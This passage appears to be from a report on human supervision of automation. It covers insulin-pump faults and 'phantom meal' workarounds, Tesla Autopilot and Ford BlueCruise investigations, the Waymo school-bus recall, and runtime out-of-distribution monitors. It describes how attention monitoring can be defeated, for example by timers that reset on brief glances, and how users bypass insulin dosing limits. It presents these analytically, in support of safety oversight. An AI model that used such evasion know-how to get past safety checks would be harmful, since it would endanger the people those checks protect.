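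This changes how often a fault and a bad input coincide. Suppose an insulin pump delivers too little insulin on one evening in 100, and its user takes extra on one evening in 100. If these events were independent, they would coincide once in 10,000 evenings, or about every 27 years. But people take extra insulin because their glucose is high, and a pump that delivers too little makes it high. If the user takes extra on half of the evenings when the pump is at fault, the two coincide once in 200 evenings. A simulation that draws faults and user inputs separately would make the combination look 50 times rarer than it is.

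Trials before release do involve people, but test drivers are trained, know that the car is unfinished, and work under an employer's rules. Patients in a trial have clinical staff to call. Few of them use the system long enough to form the habits of an owner. Training is no guarantee, as the Tempe operator's phone use showed, but it makes test results hard to transfer. For a car that needs a supervisor:

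- crashes per mile = (situations per mile that need a person) × (share of them that the person misses)

If the car needs help once per 1,000 miles and a test driver misses one such situation in 1,000, the trial will have one crash per million miles. With an owner who misses one in 50, the same car crashes every 50,000 miles.

### Four mechanisms

The oldest explanation for such misses is that operators lose vigilance and skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and the operator may know little about the plant's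 current state. Better software can therefore improve safety less than expected. If the car above improves until it needs help only once per 10,000 miles, but its owner now misses one in five of those situations, it still crashes every 50,000 miles.

Over-reliance affects even people who are alert and busy. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no alarm sounded, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts and novices both make these errors, and neither simple practice nor instructions eliminate them. In an earlier flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about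 four-fifths when its reliability varied. Relying on a machine that is nearly always right can be sensible because it frees attention for other tasks, but then nobody is checking when the machine is wrong. A user of an automated insulin system might accept a suggested dose without noticing that they typed 80 grams of carbohydrate instead of 8. According to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, the automation cannot make up for an excessive dose caused by overestimating the carbohydrate in a meal.

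Mode confusion means that a person believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines speed control with automatic steering. A firm enough turn of the wheel cancels the steering but leaves the speed control on, so the car can keep its speed and following distance while nobody steers. Even a driver who is watching the road can think that Autopilot is still steering.

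A workaround is a deliberate use of the system that its designers did not intend, usually to get a result it doesn't otherwise offer. Insulin algorithms have limits on how much they may deliver on their own. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that these limits can leave glucose high during illness, before menstruation or after fatty meals, so users have to add insulin themselves and risk overcorrecting. The research system that Ngabonziza and colleagues describe also limits manual corrections, allowing a user to add at most 2 units to a meal dose, and only when glucose is above 150 mg/dL.

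Some users get around such limits by reporting food they don't eat. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women who use open-source systems, lists these "fake carbs" among their strategies. One woman explained that the system then "reacts a little more aggressively". Clinicians sometimes recommend the practice too. In *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, Resi, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) suggest it for one commercial system during pregnancy and warn against relying on it with another. A limit that protects against overdoses can therefore lead users to give the controller false data, though it would be unfair to call this simple misuse.

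### A hidden insulin fault and a phantom meal

Maity and colleagues describe how such a workaround, which they call a phantom meal, can combine with a fault in the pump. In an illustrative case, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, and the user wants to return to 120 mg/dL after dinner.

1. The user eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and announces it. The pump logs a dose of 6 units, but a fault holds back 2 of them.
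2. Glucose stays 60 mg/dL too high. The pump offers little or no correction, because its calculation counts the missing insulin as already at work in the body.
3. The user enters a 20-gram meal and does not eat it. The pump delivers 2 more units.
4. The blockage clears and the missing 2 units enter the body.

| After | Insulin in the pump's log | Insulin that reached the body | Where glucose settles |
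|---|---|---|---|
| The real meal | 6 units | 4 units | 180 mg/dL |
| The phantom meal | 8 units | 6 units | 120 mg/dL |
| The release | 8 units | 8 units | 60 mg/dL |

The log shows 8 units for 80 grams, which looks normal. Without the phantom meal, the release would have brought glucose back to 120 mg/dL, so the fault alone would only have delayed the insulin. The example ignores the controller's adjustments. The controller might add insulin while glucose is high, which would make the fall worse, and cut background insulin once glucose drops, which would lessen the fall.

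Maity and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. The fault alone did not push glucose below their safety limit of 70 mg/dL, but the fault and the phantom meal together did. They propose detecting the fault from changes in how glucose responds to insulin. A user who suspects the pump can sometimes catch the fault sooner, replace the tubing and inject the correction with a syringe. The high reading is the same whether the user suspects the pump or enters a phantom meal, so the outcome depends on what the user thinks caused it.

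### The recall records

The sequence is plausible, but this account differs from the records of the real fault. Maity and colleagues link the sequence to the Medtronic 670G pump and, citing the FDA, attribute one death and 20,000 injuries to Medtronic's system. The FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing* (2020) lists 26,421 complaints, 2,175 injuries and one death. Their injury figure is about nine times too high, and may come from confusing injuries with complaints.

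The cause was a broken or missing retainer ring, which helps lock the insulin cartridge into the pump. According to a later version of the FDA's notice, a loose cartridge can leave a gap that prevents the pump from pushing the expected insulin into the body. If the user pushes the cartridge back in while the tubing is still connected to the body, too much insulin can enter. The excess insulin here also results from something the user does, but the action is a physical repair instead of an extra dose or a phantom meal.

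It is also unclear how many of the injuries the rings caused. In the later notice, which covers 463,464 pumps in the United States, the FDA cautions that the reported harms may not have been directly related to damaged rings. Medtronic (2021) reported that its review, which included a panel of independent medical experts, had not confirmed a direct link. The company had an interest in that result, but the FDA was similarly cautious.

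An older recall involved a fault somewhat closer to the simulated one. In 2017 Medtronic recalled certain infusion sets, the tubing that carries insulin from the pump to the body, because fluid could block a vent and cause an overdose shortly after the user changed the set. diaTribe's *Medtronic Issues Global Voluntary Recall of Certain Pump Infusion Sets* gives the company's estimate of fewer than one event per two million sets and cites 28 reports of low blood glucose in a little over a year. Faults that disturb insulin delivery are therefore well documented, but the evidence for the full sequence with a phantom meal comes from simulation.

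### Tesla's Autopilot

The record on driver supervision is much larger. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means that it steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. NHTSA investigated whether its design did enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation known as EA22002, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

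| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes covered in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. Logs from 135 incidents showed that 82% of the drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had nevertheless passed Autopilot's attention checks.

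The accidental cancellations illustrate mode confusion. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched its steering off if the driver persisted. The rival systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it, so drivers could make small corrections without changing mode. NHTSA also criticised the name Autopilot for inviting too much trust. It concluded that weak checks on drivers, combined with a system that did so much of the driving, had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

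The crash counts cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than its rivals or than ordinary driving. Tesla receives automatic data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Many rivals learn of crashes mostly from customers' claims, so they may miss more. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Fortune (2026) that Tesla's high count partly reflects better reporting. How the crashes happened is stronger evidence, because the hazards were in plain view for seconds and the drivers did not react.

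### The recall and the query into its remedy

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the software update:

- an optional setting in which one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and an accidental override cancels speed control along with steering, so that the car slows noticeably
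- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and higher warning text on some models

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes in updated cars, with no recorded injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of traction and five followed an accidental override. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The setting meant to reduce mode confusion was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change it while driving.

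The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not that the update failed. In the last year or so of the main investigation, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month, whereas 20 in four and a half months is fewer than five a month. That might reflect a real improvement, but the count was preliminary, and Tesla needed time to install the update across the fleet. A fair comparison would need the miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply.

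Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 99% of the total, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations, so it includes cars whose owners never turned on the optional setting. NHTSA had published no conclusion from its query by late 2025. Its newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires an attentive driver. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened one in October 2025 over traffic violations and crashes, and escalated another in March 2026 over poor visibility.

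### Monitoring the driver

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers get into the habit of looking away, which crash files don't show. They lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which combines speed control with steering. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample is small, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument, and a one-day test would have missed the change.

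Carmakers address driver inattention mainly by monitoring the driver. The older method uses a sensor in the steering wheel that measures the small forces from the driver's hands. A newer one uses a camera, usually with infrared light to work at night, and software that estimates where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. If the driver seems inattentive for longer than a set time, the car shows a warning, then adds sounds or vibration, and may finally slow down or lock the driver out of the system.

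These warnings do change how drivers behave. In a later IIHS study, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and they soon learned to prevent warnings from escalating. But drivers can nudge the wheel without looking at the road, and some learned the timing of the warnings and fitted other activities between them.

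Driver-monitoring cameras make inattention harder but don't prevent it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. In San Antonio, the driver had looked repeatedly at the car's central screen. The camera system reset its inattention timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, however briefly.

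Suppose such a timer sounds an alarm after five seconds of looking away. A driver who looks away for four seconds, looks back at the road for half a second, and repeats this never triggers it, although their eyes are off the road 89% of the time. A rule that adds up the time looking away over the last 30 seconds would count almost 27 seconds. For this reason, the NTSB recommends judging longer patterns of glances.

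In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that Ford's system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at an object held in the same line of sight, so a phone held up in front of the windshield would not have set off an alert. Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not detect a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else.

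Drivers also defeat monitoring on purpose. Claims Journal reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos prove that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is, because people post and share them for being striking. A member of Congress asked NHTSA whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards against blocked cameras, sunglasses and hats. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB has called for one, and points to the stricter tests that IIHS and the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP already use.

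### When people catch the machine's mistakes

Crash records leave out the occasions when a driver took over in time, so they don't show how many crashes supervision prevents. If a driver catches 98% of the system's mistakes, the records can include only crashes caused by the other 2%. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, used recordings from owners' cars to study successful takeovers. The researchers reviewed nearly 19,000 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, many of them in difficult situations, and concluded that drivers had generally stayed alert enough to intervene. These drivers may have been unusually careful, because they knew about the cameras and early buyers may be more careful than later ones. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that drivers stop supervising altogether.

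The BlueCruise crashes also show that an attentive driver can avoid stopped vehicles. Moments before each crash, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford steered around them. In Philadelphia, that driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers, so a timely reaction did not guarantee a safe outcome.

Users of insulin systems also make useful corrections. *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop* found that people who gave themselves more frequent doses, and a larger share of their daytime insulin, spent more time in the target glucose range and no more time below it. The analysis used existing data, and people who dose often may also count carbohydrates more carefully, so it doesn't prove that extra doses are harmless. But it is evidence against seeing users mainly as a source of danger.

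People can add errors, as a remote agent did in Austin by giving a Waymo car wrong advice about a stopped school bus. They are most useful when they know something the sensors cannot detect. The CamAPS FX insulin system has a "Boost" function, which makes the algorithm deliver more insulin for a while. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Using a Smartphone Application Hosting a Closed-loop Algorithm*, young people described using it when they were ill or when their glucose was high for no clear reason. Boost meets much the same need as a phantom meal without giving the controller false information about food. It would not reveal a blocked pump, though, and a user who boosts during a hidden delivery fault could still have too much insulin when the blockage clears.

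## A worked case: driverless taxis and stopped school buses

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. This behaviour could result from components that work badly together, unfamiliar surroundings or wrong advice from a person. The federal records are detailed enough to check all three explanations.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the side. When a bus uses them on a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop, because children may be crossing.

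### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal evaluation, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. Waymo said, as reported in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

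Most of the other known incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14, or about 1.5 a week. Waymo gives its chronology in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

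| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19 | The school year begins in Austin |
| August 20 | Date of the software release that Waymo later recalls |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs this release widely across its fleet |
| September 22 | The Atlanta incident; also the date of the first event that Waymo later traces to the release |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens its evaluation, prompted by a media report |
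| October 30 | Waymo decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

On November 20 the district demanded that Waymo stop operating while school buses run, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's argument that the software updates were "clearly not working", since five violations had occurred after Waymo announced the updates in a November 5 letter. That conclusion was premature because all five happened by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the updates, so the cars involved may still have had the old software.

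Waymo refused to stop, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). NHTSA was also pressing Waymo by then. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on the agency's behalf whether Waymo had paused its service and whether it planned a recall.

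### What the recall report blames

Waymo reported a narrow defect: cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus would sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

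These features predated the problem. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed still.

The remedy leaves little doubt that two of the software's aims conflicted, because the updated version no longer "prioritize[s] moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over waiting for the bus. The report doesn't use the word "conflict", and its field for the cause of the defect is empty. Waiting for a school bus and making way for one are each sensible aims, but here they called for opposite actions, and the software chose the wrong one. A change in a third component, prediction, exposed the conflict. The case closely resembles the earlier example of a planner tuned to an older detector.

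The report leaves open how well the new prediction method worked. It might have been better overall and still have produced these judgments, or it might have misread stopped buses as buses about to pull away. In the second case, the hazard would have begun with an ordinary prediction error, but the features for making way would still have turned that error into a violation.

This account does not cover every violation the Austin cameras recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between September 25 and November 14, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations are not among them. Some of those may have occurred before the August release reached the cars, and others may have had another cause. The district's head of transportation told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which fits the defect, but he also said that some did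 not stop at all.

### Violations after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district.

Such a test could easily have missed the problem. If the software fails in one encounter out of 1,000 and the two cars make 100 passes in the four hours, the chance that all 100 go well is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. At that volume, a fault this rare would still cause several violations a week across the fleet.

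By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes one on December 19, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

The best-documented incident took place on January 12. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus was picking up students on an undivided street with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's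 stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also investigate what caused these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

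That majority is hard to reconcile with the public counts. Austin alone recorded 19 violations before the fix was complete and only five more by mid-January. Either at least 20 later incidents exist, most of them not public, or NHTSA left out many of Austin's early ones. A majority also doesn't imply a higher rate. The recalled software was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and March 2026. The fix may therefore have cut violations per mile by more than half. But it clearly did not make the cars reliable around school buses, which was the district's practical concern.

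### Interaction, environment or people

The documents support the explanation that an interaction between components caused the violations of autumn 2025. Waymo itself described the mechanism in a filing that the law requires to be accurate, and admitting to a defect in its own release was not obviously convenient. This kind of hazard was also foreseeable. An analyst who used STPA and asked when it would be dangerous to make way for a bus would soon think of children getting off it.

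A change in the environment is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The school year began in Austin a few weeks before the new software spread through the fleet, so a rise in violations that autumn could partly reflect more encounters with buses. The recalled release also could not explain any violation before mid-September. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations "since May 2025", but doesn't say when each one happened. When NHTSA opened its evaluation, it thought earlier incidents were likely.

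But more encounters would raise the number of violations without making each encounter riskier. No official document describes a change in the buses, the roads or the law, and stopped school buses were not new to the fleet, which met thousands of them a week. Differences between buses might still matter, since lights and stop arms vary by manufacturer, and the December test used several makes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and whether its approach varied by location. The answers could show whether exposure or local conditions played a part.

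Human error explains part of the January 12 incident. The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent an appropriate query, but the agent answered it incorrectly. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was moving to make way for the bus, so the November fix could have worked as designed without preventing this violation.

The agent's answer also explains only part of the incident, because Waymo's cars can discard remote advice, and this one accepted a "No" while two stop arms and a set of flashing lights were in front of it. The incident was partly an interaction hazard, since the software's uncertainty and the agent's mistake were unsafe in combination. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause. It has not reported what the agent could see on the screen, how long the agent took to answer, what the software's confidence level was, or whether remote staff were involved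 in the other violations.

The causes of the incidents after the fix are unknown. They could be a part of the original conflict that the update missed, remote advice, or something nobody has yet described publicly.

### Waymo and its critics

Waymo says that none of these incidents involved a collision, and that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working as the cars passed the buses. Peña said in January that he was confident Waymo's safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient when it announced the recall. After NHTSA opened the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

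The absence of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence, because there were few violations. At 95% confidence, 24 passes without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about one in eight, by the formula for rare events. Working sensors are a reason to think the true rate is much lower, but they can't always prevent a collision. On January 23, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The incident did not appear to involve a bus. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

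Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, disputes the comparison with human drivers. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do. As a crude check, Austin's bus cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 passes are about 0.7% of that, so its cars did better than other traffic only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

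They probably did not. Even if 600 of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars worked in Austin and each drove as much as three ordinary cars, they would equal 1,800 ordinary cars, or 0.7% of about 260,000. A city of around a million people has far more than 260,000 cars. The estimate ignores where and when the cars drive, and it covers violations, while Peña may have meant collisions. Still, Koopman is more likely to be right than wrong about violations during those months.

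Koopman also objects to Waymo's decision to keep driving. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or routed them away from buses, and as far as he knows it did neither. He argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes is a fair reason not to ground the whole fleet, but a much weaker reason to reject a pause limited to school-bus hours in one city, particularly when violations had continued after the fix.

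### Who noticed first

Waymo says its field monitoring identified the September 22 event, the first it traced to the defect. It is unclear from the report when the monitoring flagged that event, or whether it was the Atlanta incident. The descriptions differ slightly, since the car in Waymo's account "slowed to 5 mph" and the one in Atlanta stopped. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and NHTSA opened its evaluation the same month because of a news report. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Waymo would have acted as quickly without the video.

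Koopman argued that if the behaviour was old, Waymo had either missed it or left it uncorrected, and that if it was new, validation had failed to catch it and the miles driven on earlier software provided little evidence about it. Waymo says the defect covered by the recall was new. The company tested the August release before installing it and has not publicly explained why those tests missed the problem.

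Detection also depended on which school districts had cameras. Austin's buses record every illegal pass automatically, while reports from Atlanta, according to Koopman, depend on somebody seeing the car. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents. Nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars behaved better there without knowing how closely the district monitored illegal passes.

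## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting unsafe outcomes

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses for weeks before its engineers found the cause. A runtime monitor on each car could in principle raise an alarm within seconds. Researchers have developed two main types. One checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the learned component's training data. The other predicts what the system is about to do and checks whether that would be unsafe, even if the input looks familiar.

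### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The simplest monitors in the first family estimate how common each kind of input was in the training data and flag the rare kinds. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges in every training image, and fitted a curve to the distribution of each property. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is extreme, for example in the outermost 1%. This method needs little computation and is easy to inspect. But if the four properties varied independently, it would reject about 4% of ordinary images at that cutoff, and it could accept an image of a runway with a truck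 parked on it.

Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds an image less accurately when it is unlike the training images, so the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image can measure how unfamiliar the image is. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested this method on a simulated emergency braking system. One network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car ahead, and a second network controlled the brakes. The camera network was trained on images with little or no rain, and its average error was about half a metre. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

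A single high score is weak evidence. In an ordinary run, the score rose because the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign poorly, and it fell after the car passed the sign.

### Accumulating evidence of drift

A conformal test martingale combines many scores into one running total. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that the new data resemble the old. The total M starts at 1, and for each new input the monitor does the following:

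1. Compute the input's strangeness score.
2. Compute p, the share of all scores so far (including the new one) that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. A very strange input has a p close to 0.
3. Multiply M by ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
4. Raise an alarm if M has reached a chosen level C.

With ε = 0.5, a p of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p of 1 halves it. Three inputs in a row with a p of 0.01 would take M from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bets are fair because the multiplier averages exactly 1. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) formally defines a test martingale as a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value equal to its present value. Nobody knows the best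 ε in advance, so practical versions average over many values.

Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the false alarms:

- chance that M ever reaches C, if nothing has changed ≤ 1/C

*Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that with an alarm level of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If each of 3,000 cars ran its own monitor, the expected number of cars with a false alarm would be at most 30.

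The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same data is equally likely, as in a shuffled set of photographs. Successive video frames violate this assumption because each one looks much like the last. Cai and Koutsoukos note that their martingale would therefore keep rising on video even in familiar conditions. To avoid this, they had the autoencoder generate several variants of each image and computed a separate martingale from each set of variants. The alarm is triggered when a running total of the logarithms of these martingales passes a threshold. They chose this threshold by trial, so Ville's inequality does not limit how often the alarm is false.

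The method nevertheless did well in simulation. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in the training images, and the monitor detected all 92, on average just under a second after the rain passed that level. It raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs, and none with some settings.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a monitor raises alarms when the data are not exchangeable. Each forecast they monitored covered the next 96 time steps. Two consecutive forecasts overlap in 95 of those steps, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. In simulated data where nothing changed, they set the alarm level so that at most 5% of runs should ever have a false alarm. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without the overlap and in 58 or 59 with it. On real data such as weather and electricity records, all 180 runs raised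 an alarm, whereas at most nine would have done so if the scores had been exchangeable. Using only every 96th score removed most of the alarms.

Insulin algorithms have the same problem. If an algorithm forecasts glucose an hour ahead every five minutes, consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 readings. A monitor that avoided the overlap would get only one score an hour, and low blood glucose can become dangerous in that time.

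A martingale can also completely miss a large change. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry simulated pairs of numbers and scored each pair by how well the first number predicted the second. When the average of both numbers moved from 0 to 2, M grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When the averages moved to 20 and 10, M did not grow, because the relation between the two numbers stayed the same. The predictions also stayed as accurate as before, so the missed change was harmless for forecasting. It might not be harmless for control, since an algorithm can correctly forecast that a user's glucose is about to fall to an unsafe 55 mg/dL.

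### Forecasting a violation

The second family of monitors looks for this kind of danger directly. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, start from a written safety requirement, such as keeping at least a distance c from every obstacle. They turn it into a number called the robustness value:

- ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five time steps) − c

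A positive ρ means that the system meets the requirement, and a negative one means that it does not. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. A network takes the system's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor computes ρ from these predictions.
3. It compares its earlier predictions of ρ with what actually happened, and sets a safety margin wide enough to have covered most of the errors.
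4. It raises an alarm if the predicted ρ is smaller than the margin.

The target is a margin that is wide enough 90% of the time. The monitor adjusts the margin as it runs, using a method called adaptive conformal prediction:

- δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ·(0.1 − e(t))

Here δ(t) is the share of past errors that the margin may leave uncovered, and γ sets how quickly δ(t) adjusts. e(t) is 1 if the latest margin was too narrow and 0 otherwise. One margin that is too narrow lowers δ(t) as much as nine adequate ones raise it, so a run of bad predictions quickly widens the margin.

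This method does not need exchangeable data, and its guarantee holds under any distribution shift. But the guarantee applies only to the average over a long run. With the researchers' γ of 0.005, the margin is guaranteed to be wide enough in only about 80% of steps over a 200-step run. The failures can also cluster, for instance in the last few steps before a crash.

The monitor also uses incremental learning to improve its predictions in new conditions. It saves the episodes it predicted badly, sorts them into groups, and trains an extra predictor for each group. In operation, it uses whichever predictor best fits the current situation.

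They tested the monitor in two simulations. In the first, a network that used 21 lidar beams steered a small racing car around a hallway 1.5 metres wide. The researchers then removed five beams or added noise. In the second, a controller trained with one other car on a two-lane track had to drive among up to five. Each cell below gives the share of violations that the monitor caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

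| New condition | Prediction only | With adaptive margin | With margin and incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, five beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Hallway, strong noise | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Track, up to five other cars | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

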